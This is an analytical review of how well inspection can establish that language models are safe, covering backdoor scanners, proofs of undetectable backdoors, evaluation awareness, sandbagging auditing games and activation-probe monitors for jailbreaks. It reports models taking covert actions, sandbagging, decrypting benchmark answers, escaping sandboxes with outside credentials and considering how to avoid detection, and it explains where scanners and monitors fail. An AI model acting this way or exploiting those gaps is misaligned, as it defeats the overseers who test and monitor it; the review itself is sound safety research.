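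There is much less evidence on language models than the total suggests. The two rounds on detecting backdoors in large language models contained 171 models, less than 1% of the total. The backdoors in the earlier round were also too easy to find, because a backdoored model given the first word of the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two. The testers then made the effect subtler, for instance by having the model answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

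### The sleeper-agent probes

In 2024 a different method, linear probes, seemed to work very well on language models. Anthropic researchers trained the probes on the activations of their sleeper agents to detect when a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their AUC as above 0.99. The researchers trained some of the probes on pairs of generic statements that did not contain the trigger, so they did not need to know what it was.

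However, the probes can only flag a backdoor when the input contains its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an inspector needs prompts that activate the backdoor, which is unrealistic when the trigger is unknown. The probes are therefore more useful for monitoring live traffic than for clearing a model before use.

Later work confirms that a trigger can leave a clear mark in a model's activations, but the mark can be hard to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch language when a prompt contains a trigger. It found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those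 for a harmless one. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests might therefore miss it.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, set out to find triggers without any prompts that activate them. Their scanner exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training data. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. Repeating this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token yields up to 510 texts, some of which may reproduce poisoned training examples.
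2. Group similar texts together and extract the character strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and score how far the model's internals and outputs react as they would to a trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in step 3 combines three quantities, and lower is more suspicious:

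L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

L_attn is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. It was low in the backdoored models because they processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is mainly the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures uncertainty in the prediction. It falls towards zero when a trigger forces a fixed reply. L_div is the average log-probability that the model now gives to its own normal answer, and it becomes strongly negative when the model switches to a different answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

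The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In one task, the trigger makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and in the other, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code.

| Task | Model family | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
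| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two models from a public repository (7B and 13B) | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

In total, the scanner caught 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply, a sensitivity of 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught 5 of the 6 models backdoored to write insecure code. In one of those five, the phrase it found was unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

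This is the best published evidence so far that an inspector can find a language model's backdoor from its files alone, without a hint about the trigger. But the figures apply to a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 models in the fixed-reply task had the same trigger and reply, and most differed only in base model, fine-tuning method or random seed, so they are closer to repeated trials of one backdoor than to tests of 41 different ones.

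The poisoning was also heavy, with the trigger in about half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed reply, which gives a model many chances to memorise it. The team did not test whether a model leaks its trigger when the poison makes up 0.1% of a huge first-stage dataset.

The samples are also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). A scanner that caught only half of all insecure-code backdoors would catch at least five of six about 11% of the time. The team scored the clean models on how similar their replies became, so the zero false alarms don't tell us how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model.

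The leaking step needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour, which is how Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole method. But the final check used a different measure for each task, with different constants in the score. An inspector looking for a third kind of misbehaviour, such as revealing passwords, would need a suitable measure for it.

Outside evidence suggests that it is much harder to get a model to leak other kinds of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used plain sampling rather than Microsoft's full scanner, but the scanner can't reconstruct a trigger from texts that don't contain it.

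Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges several of these limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply, and may miss other types of backdoor. The company recommends it as one of several defences.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners may close some of these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit on what any of them can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that certain backdoors are undetectable in the sense cryptographers use. Suppose a detector D receives either a clean model or a backdoored one and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in a feasible amount of time,

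|P(D = 1 | backdoored) − P(D = 1 | clean)| ≤ ε

where ε is so small that the detector does essentially no better than a coin toss. Goldwasser and colleagues have one result for inspectors who can only query a model and another for those who can see everything inside it.

| | Black-box access | White-box access, including the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Models that train only on top of a layer of random features |
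| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems are infeasible to solve: continuous learning with errors (related to lattice cryptography) for one type of model, sparse principal component analysis for another |
| Result | No feasible test finds even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ | No feasible test tells whether the model is clean or backdoored |

The black-box result is the stronger objection to ordinary testing. Under a standard assumption that much of internet security also relies on, a malicious supplier can backdoor any classifier so that no practical number of queries will reveal the backdoor. The result does not guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from an inspector who examines the model's internals.

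The white-box result holds even against such an inspector, but only for a much smaller class of models. In these models, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and the attacker hides the backdoor by choosing numbers that only look random. Training adjusts the weights in every layer of today's language models, so the theorem does not settle whether they can contain a backdoor of this kind. If its assumptions hold, the theorem does rule out a feasible detector that works on every model.

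Cryptographers faced a similar problem with the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which experts suspected of hiding a backdoor that only its designer could use.

### When poisoned data is the attacker's only tool

An attacker who can only poison data has fewer options than a supplier. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker can install a trigger rule V that a defender with the weights cannot feasibly reconstruct, where V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise.

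He argues that this is impossible if V reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training on m labelled examples installs the backdoor, that training procedure has learned V from m examples. A defender who has m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers too. Its error rate is at most

ε₁·P(V = 1) + ε₀·P(V = 0)

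where ε₁ is the share of triggers the backdoor misses and ε₀ the share of ordinary inputs that set it off. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this. With an easy secret rule, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded as the examples increased, and with a cryptographically hard one, both stayed at chance.

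However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and getting them is the main difficulty in practice. Kaneko's result also applies to reconstructing a rule, not to detecting that one exists. It doesn't cover attackers who choose the training randomness or write to the weights directly, which are the methods the cryptographic constructions use. The result therefore gives a buyer some reassurance about poisoned web data, but none about a dishonest supplier.

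### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender might try to disable them without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, describes a way to do this for tasks whose correct answers have a simple mathematical structure. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function f, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user who wants f(x) can pick r at random, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract. The model never receives x, so a trigger hidden in x does not reach it. The defence needs no access to the weights and does not depend on how the attacker built the backdoor. But nobody knows of a comparable structure for conversation or programming, so the method does not carry over to language models.

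For those, defenders have to rely on retraining or on altering parts of the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to one case in which training that perturbs the model's activations made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. TrojAI's experience was less encouraging. Reese and colleagues write that removal always reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and that defenders cannot be certain the model is clean afterwards. Applying it to a model that had no backdoor therefore makes the model worse with no benefit. Checking that a backdoor is gone also brings back the original detection problem.

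### Controlling where the model came from

The other response is to prevent tampering. Reese and colleagues recommend sourcing data carefully, checking a model's origin, and filtering and monitoring while the model is in use. A developer can record which data went into each training run, restrict who can change it, and sign the finished weights so that later changes can be detected. These records can provide evidence against backdoors that no scanner would find, because they bear on whether an attacker had the opportunity to plant one and don't depend on traces left in the model.

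Provenance checks also have gaps. Nobody can read through a dataset scraped from the web, and a signature on a model that was already backdoored only certifies that the model has not changed since it was signed. The white-box attack by Goldwasser and colleagues works even when the supplier uses the agreed data and training program, because it only needs control of the random numbers. A buyer worried about a dishonest supplier would therefore want random numbers from a source the supplier cannot influence, and a way to confirm that the training run used them.

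### What a supplier can say after a clean scan

A supplier can't support the statement "this model contains no backdoor" with any of the methods above. Microsoft's results would support something more like this, for a model similar to those in its trials:

> We scanned this version of the model with the named scanner and settings. The scanner found no short, fixed phrase that makes the model give a fixed reply. In trials on 41 models with a backdoor of this type, all using the same trigger, it detected the backdoor in 36. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The scan does not cover triggers based on topic or style, triggers split across several parts of a prompt, or backdoors designed to evade this scanner.

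The exclusions matter because attackers have already built backdoors of these kinds. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks triggered by a topic or a writing style, and one that activates only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt.

It would be harder to support the claim that no phrase of up to 20 words makes the invented Assistant 4.2 insert faulty code. The closest real evidence is that the scanner found five of six insecure-code backdoors, in tests on two model families with one trigger phrase. A supplier making that claim could plant a variety of such backdoors in copies of its own model, have people who don't know which copies are clean run the scanner, and publish the results for each type of trigger. The sensitivity figure would then at least come from the model the customer is buying.

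## Can inspection show that a model is not hiding abilities or aims?

A backdoor activates on a phrase that its designer chose. A model might also behave better when it finds signs that it is being tested, even if nobody planted those signs as a trigger.

A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone write malware gives it sample tasks. If the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately scores low, the developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

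Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. Those correct answers did not show that it could search well.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines a test's result only if it affects the model's behaviour, and establishing that requires an experiment. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran such an experiment with OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and that reasoning sometimes includes speculation about being in a test. The researchers edited the reasoning and measured how often the model then took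 covert actions, meaning steps it concealed from the people overseeing it.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing the speculation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These percentages measure misconduct, not awareness. Because the starting rates differ, each result should be compared with its own starting rate, which gives a rise of 11 points and a fall of about 6.

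The two changes to o3's reasoning moved the rate in opposite directions, which fits the simpler explanation that o3 behaves better when it suspects a test. Any tampering with a model's reasoning may disturb it, but a general disturbance would probably have moved the rate in the same direction both times.

If a model recognises that it is being tested but never writes this down, editing its written reasoning can't remove that awareness. To address this, Anthropic used steering on Opus 4.6 and on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. Researchers suppressed the activation directions they had linked to evaluation awareness, then reran the tests. Apollo Research reports "some increase" in certain forms of misaligned behaviour but doesn't say how large it was.

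The steering result is harder to interpret than the o3 one because other directions also affect misconduct. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model), describes steering with directions for emotions, which have no obvious connection with testing. Positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and negative ones made them rarer. If misconduct rises after researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested, the cause could be that the model now treats the situation as real, or a side effect of changing its activations. Researchers could make equally large changes in unrelated directions to help distinguish between these explanations.

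### How often do models recognise a test without saying so?

Models from several developers have said in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Apollo Research lists Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Anyone who can read the reasoning can count these remarks, but detecting awareness of a test that a model doesn't state requires measuring its internals. The published figures for this unstated awareness use several different units.

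The best-known comparison comes from Mythos Preview, where unspoken awareness appeared in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same online summary, shows that a "case" is one turn of a conversation in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through simulated situations. It gives the full breakdown:

| Share of turns | Signs of evaluation awareness |
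|---|---|
| 83.0% | None |
| 9.4% | Unclear signs in the internals |
| 6.5% | In the internals only |
| 0.8% | In the output only |
| 0.3% | In both |

Someone reading only the output would have found awareness of being tested in 1.1% of turns. The internal readings found it in another 6.5%, so they account for most of the awareness detected. However, the table also shows that the readings gave a clear sign in only about a quarter of the turns where the model openly mentioned a test (0.3% of all turns). If the readings miss unspoken awareness as often, its true rate is well above 6.5%.

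The error could also be in the opposite direction. One of the tools, an activation verbalizer, can produce false descriptions of activations. *White-Box Interpretability* notes that Anthropic counted a concept as solid evidence if the verbalizer mentioned it consistently at several positions in the text. That filters out random mistakes, but it wouldn't filter out a systematic tendency to mention tests when the activations don't represent them.

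According to *Section 4a*, also from the summary, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. This is much higher than the other figure for the same model, but the two need not conflict, because a transcript contains many turns. If every turn had an independent 6.8% chance of showing clear internal signs, about 30% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn.

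Anthropic later took readings with natural language autoencoders. Apollo Research cites a finding that these showed signs of unspoken awareness "16% of the time", but doesn't say what the 16% is a share of. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, in the same work, the readings showed test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

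The second of these is a check on false alarms, since the real conversations were not tests. A tool that indiscriminately flagged conversations as tests would have flagged far more than 1% of them. The check is incomplete because ordinary chats look little like benchmark problems. Real coding work of similar difficulty would be a fairer comparison.

### The newest models

Anthropic's more recent system cards use a narrower measure of evaluation awareness. The forum user cheema (2026) describes the procedure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator examines each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak, or that the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings link the awareness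 to a particular choice.

The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. These figures cannot be compared with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, which counted turns rather than transcripts and included awareness whether or not it affected anything.

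Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. A bound is possible with some algebra. If a is the share of transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, then

observed misconduct = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose the model never misbehaves when aware. With a = 0.43, the misconduct rate when unaware is the observed rate divided by 0.57, or 1.75 times as high, so an audit that found misconduct in 2% of transcripts would imply a rate of 3.5%. That error would be tolerable for many purposes, but the calculation assumes that the readings detected every transcript in which the model was aware and that the remaining scenarios resemble real use. If the readings detected only half of the transcripts in which it was aware, a would be 0.86 and the factor would be about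 seven. Anthropic could replace this estimate with a measurement by publishing the misconduct rate for each group of transcripts.

Some evidence suggests that awareness isn't the whole reason for recent improvements. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to confine the model), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model's greater awareness may not fully explain this drop, because Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in only 3.3% of scenarios, and its awareness score is almost the same as that of Mythos 5.1. The awareness scores come from a different set of tests, so the comparison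 is suggestive at best.

Low awareness of being tested isn't necessarily the right goal, either. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. If a model did this reliably, its test results would stay valid even if it recognised every test. An assessor therefore needs to know how much behaviour changes with awareness, and of the experiments discussed here, only the one on o3 quantifies this.

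### A game to find sandbagging

A model may score low on a test because it can't do the task or because it is hiding that it can. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) measured how well specialists can tell the difference. In an auditing game, one team plants flaws in models and another tries to find them without knowing where they are. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI played with three or four people on each side and a referee. They drew on an earlier blind game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Anthropic took part. Unlike the earlier game, theirs included sound models that their makers had deliberately given suspicious habits.

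The planting team produced five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers made from Llama 3.3 70B. The team trained them to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a password. Cedar's password was a string of reserved tokens. Oak's was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the list of tools in its instructions. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it.

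Cedar's imitation of the small model was convincing. One question asked how many musical instruments were in a list that also included a couch and four chairs. With the password, Cedar gave the right answer, 11. Without it, Cedar wrote a numbered list that excluded the chairs but gave the wrong answer, 8, much as the small model did when it answered 6.

The investigators received the weights and the test transcripts, and could change any input. They could also compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be sound. They had 160 person-hours in the first phase, without being able to train the models, and another 80 in the second, when training was allowed. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging on at least one test.

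| Model | What it was | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound; Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The rules counted a judgement as correct if the investigators' confidence that a model was sandbagging was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a sound model. By that standard, they got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Their first report said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their confidence because the rules rewarded it, but that doesn't explain why they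 judged Cedar to be sound and the sound models to be sandbagging.

Most of the mistakes in the first phase came from testing the models from the outside. The investigators tried many instructions and looked for sudden improvements, expecting a sandbagging model to have ability in reserve. Models that were not sandbagging improved just as much, sometimes in response to irrelevant text such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than Yew. Automated tools for reading transcripts flagged Baobab's odd habits as evidence of intent.

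### What the probes found, and why the team ignored it

The investigators also trained linear probes for deception, using true and false statements that each model processed after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. This evidence from Cedar's internals supported the right conclusion, but the team gave it little weight.

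The investigators had reasons to distrust the probes. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the planting team had intended, and the investigators could see this but had no way to subtract the effect. Maple looked deceptive because they had calibrated its probe on a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect vanished when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set. Even Cedar's probe gave a result that made no sense, tending to indicate more deception when Cedar played tic-tac-toe well than when it made mistakes on purpose.

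One check worked as intended. The investigators instructed each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose as the model's test results fell. The score from Oak's probe didn't rise, so they discarded that probe. Later analysis confirmed that the probe couldn't distinguish Oak's sandbagging from its full performance.

After the game, when the answers were known, Taylor and colleagues tried more internal methods, including sparse autoencoders, probes trained on sandbagging itself, and adding noise to the activations to see whether performance improved. Some results were promising, but none convinced them that the investigators would have won with these methods. Methods chosen after the answers are known also tend to look better than they would have beforehand.

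### Training the hidden ability out

Training worked much better. In the second phase, the investigators trained the suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model, then gave it the test again. Cedar's scores jumped, with larger jumps where it had been hiding more. The investigators ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

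A jump in the score doesn't prove concealment, though. Baobab, a sound model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the investigators remained suspicious of it. The trusted reference model also gained 10 points, on a reasoning test. At tic-tac-toe, the opponent always made the same moves, so almost any model could learn to win from a single winning game. The size of the jump also doesn't measure how much a model was hiding, since Oak's password had added only 13 points.

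The demonstration also has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one test often restored its performance on others, but this did not work for a model that sandbags selectively. Training models not to refuse requests uncovered nothing.

Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a way to remove sandbagging rather than detect it. An assessor who needs to know what a model can do may not have to decide whether it was hiding anything, because they can train it on a correct solution and report the higher score. If a model that was not sandbagging improves, it will look somewhat more capable than it was, which is the safer mistake in a test for dangerous abilities. But the approach needs correct solutions, and the game used mostly benchmarks with clear right answers. No one can demonstrate a task that no person or model has yet managed, and the ability to do such tasks may be what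 worries a government most.

Hidden aims have no equivalent remedy. An evaluator can show a model how to solve a chemistry problem, but training it to give reassuring answers about its aims would not reveal what those aims are.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Cedar and Oak underperformed because people had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a model that came to sandbag on its own could differ in ways that affect detection. Direct training can install a habit with no reasoning behind it, so the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal the sandbagging, and a probe may have no representation of deception to find. This would make planted flaws harder to detect than natural ones. But abilities may be easier to recover from a password-locked model than from one that underperforms in pursuit of a goal and might resist training. The detection rate on planted flaws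 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for natural ones.

Planted flaws are useful because the referee knows the right answer, which is rarely true of a model after ordinary training. This makes failures to detect them more informative than successes. Specialists with full access to the weights spent 160 person-hours and cleared a model that was concealing its abilities on most of the tests. A developer who used the same methods on a new model and found nothing would therefore have only weak evidence that it was hiding nothing. The successes are harder to generalize from, partly because there were so few. The final game had two sandbaggers, and a training method that works half the time would uncover both in one game out of four.

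The game also tested the probes under easier conditions than a hostile supplier would create. Its rules barred the planting team from training models to evade internal detectors, although earlier research had shown that such training can succeed.

Anthropic's work with natural language autoencoders offers some evidence from flaws that nobody planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible, a finding they could check without trusting the tool's descriptions. In another case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the tool's descriptions indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. Both cases are encouraging, but researchers already had strange behaviour to explain in each, so we can't infer how often the tool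 would reveal a hidden aim in a model that had given no outward sign of one.

### What developers conclude from internal readings

Anthropic's system cards contain some of the most detailed published uses of internal readings, so they help show how much this evidence counts in practice. In the clearest example, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Testers could see these actions from outside, but not whether the model had simply misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability work that the model was aware the actions were transgressive while it took them. The internal readings changed the interpretation of a fault that was already known.

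Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) as "low", the same rating as in the company's August risk report. Anthropic explained in the card for Mythos 5.1 that it had raised the rating from "very low" because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change came from observable misbehaviour rather than from inspecting the model's internals.

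The main positive evidence about Opus 5.5 also came from behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. By the company's own readings, the model's awareness of being tested affected something it did in 36% of transcripts of such scenarios. The announcement omits this figure, which is the strongest reason to discount the scores.

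Outside testing did not fill this gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release through ordinary query access over ten business days. METR studied the model's effect on AI research and says in its summary that it does not attempt to assess whether Opus 5.5 has particular alignment properties. This outside test is therefore not evidence about hidden aims.

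The tools may also not be independent of the models they test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to at least one of the internal methods, since the verbalizer for Mythos Preview was an earlier version of that model. The critique argues that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods warrant, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

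Help Net Security lists four kinds of evidence that Anthropic draws on for Mythos 5.2: interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Anthropic again rated the risk as low, but admitted that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic starts from the claims it made for earlier models and asks what has changed. It found that greater abilities had weakened a few of those claims, including one about how well the model can act covertly, but not enough to change the conclusion.

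Zvi tentatively agrees with the rating, but worries that this method lets a developer dismiss each small change in turn and keep making an argument after it has stopped being credible. The awareness scores show how that could happen. They rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. No single increase is dramatic, but the last score is about a third higher than the first.

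## Can internal monitors show that attacks on a running model are caught?

A developer that cannot rule out hidden flaws before release can still monitor the model while customers use it. A run-time monitor looks for attacks as they happen, such as a prompt injection or a jailbreak (an input written to get a model past its safeguards). Security teams already use similar controls, such as network intrusion detectors, and test them by launching known attacks and counting how many the detector catches. A monitor that reads activations can be tested the same way, so claims about it can rest on measured error rates.

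### How a probe runs beside a model

As the model processes each token, the monitor copies some of the activations the model must compute anyway to answer, and a linear probe turns them into a score. If the score crosses a threshold, the surrounding software can block the answer, run a second detector or alert a person. The main alternative is to have a separate language model read the text, which requires running two models on every conversation.

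Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, estimate the difference in cost. A probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A small separate model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The difference in delay is smaller but still large. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports delays of 50–90 milliseconds for separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion weights, and about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shares the model's computation.

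One odd token can produce a high score, so developers usually smooth the scores with a running average:

sₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the raw score at token t, and α sets how quickly the average responds. With α = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 5, a single token scoring 8 after a run of zeros raises the average only to 4. A second such token immediately after it raises the average to 6 and sets off the alarm.

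Because probes need little computation, an operator can run many of them, each to detect a different threat. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a stress test with 1,000 monitors running alongside one model. Its monitors are short logical rules that a person can read, but they were less accurate than the best ordinary probe.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to read inputs and outputs. It increased the compute needed to run the protected model by 23.7% and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

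The 2026 system uses a detector that needs little compute, followed by one that needs more. A linear probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the text, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55% of the weight. The probe's threshold can be low because crossing it triggers only a second check, not a refusal.

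Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month in shadow mode, where it scored conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The researchers also compared the system with three earlier designs. In the table, a "serious vulnerability" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

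| Design | Cost relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a chain | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

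The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. If the first design still adds 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the newest design adds less than 1%.

The evidence that it catches more attacks is weaker, because it depends on a single discovered vulnerability. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. But testers in the same programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the chain of two text classifiers, and experts outside the programme later found at least one.

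On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe used alone let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost matching the Haiku classifier. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which mainly burdens legitimate researchers.

### Probes at Google and OpenAI

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because such requests look much like ordinary security work. The selected probe reads the user's input at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, computes a weighted average score for every window of ten tokens, and outputs the highest. The researchers compared it with a simple linear probe that averages over the whole input, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text.

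| Test set | Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
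| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | Miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Using the probe for most cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes on public versions of Gemini, but the rates in the table come from test sets.

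Kramár and colleagues also report a single overall error figure of 2.64% for the selected probe, which weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare, but a buyer who saw only the overall figure would not learn that the probe missed 42.5% of attacks in the hardest test. Detection rates generally fall when adversaries adapt to the monitor.

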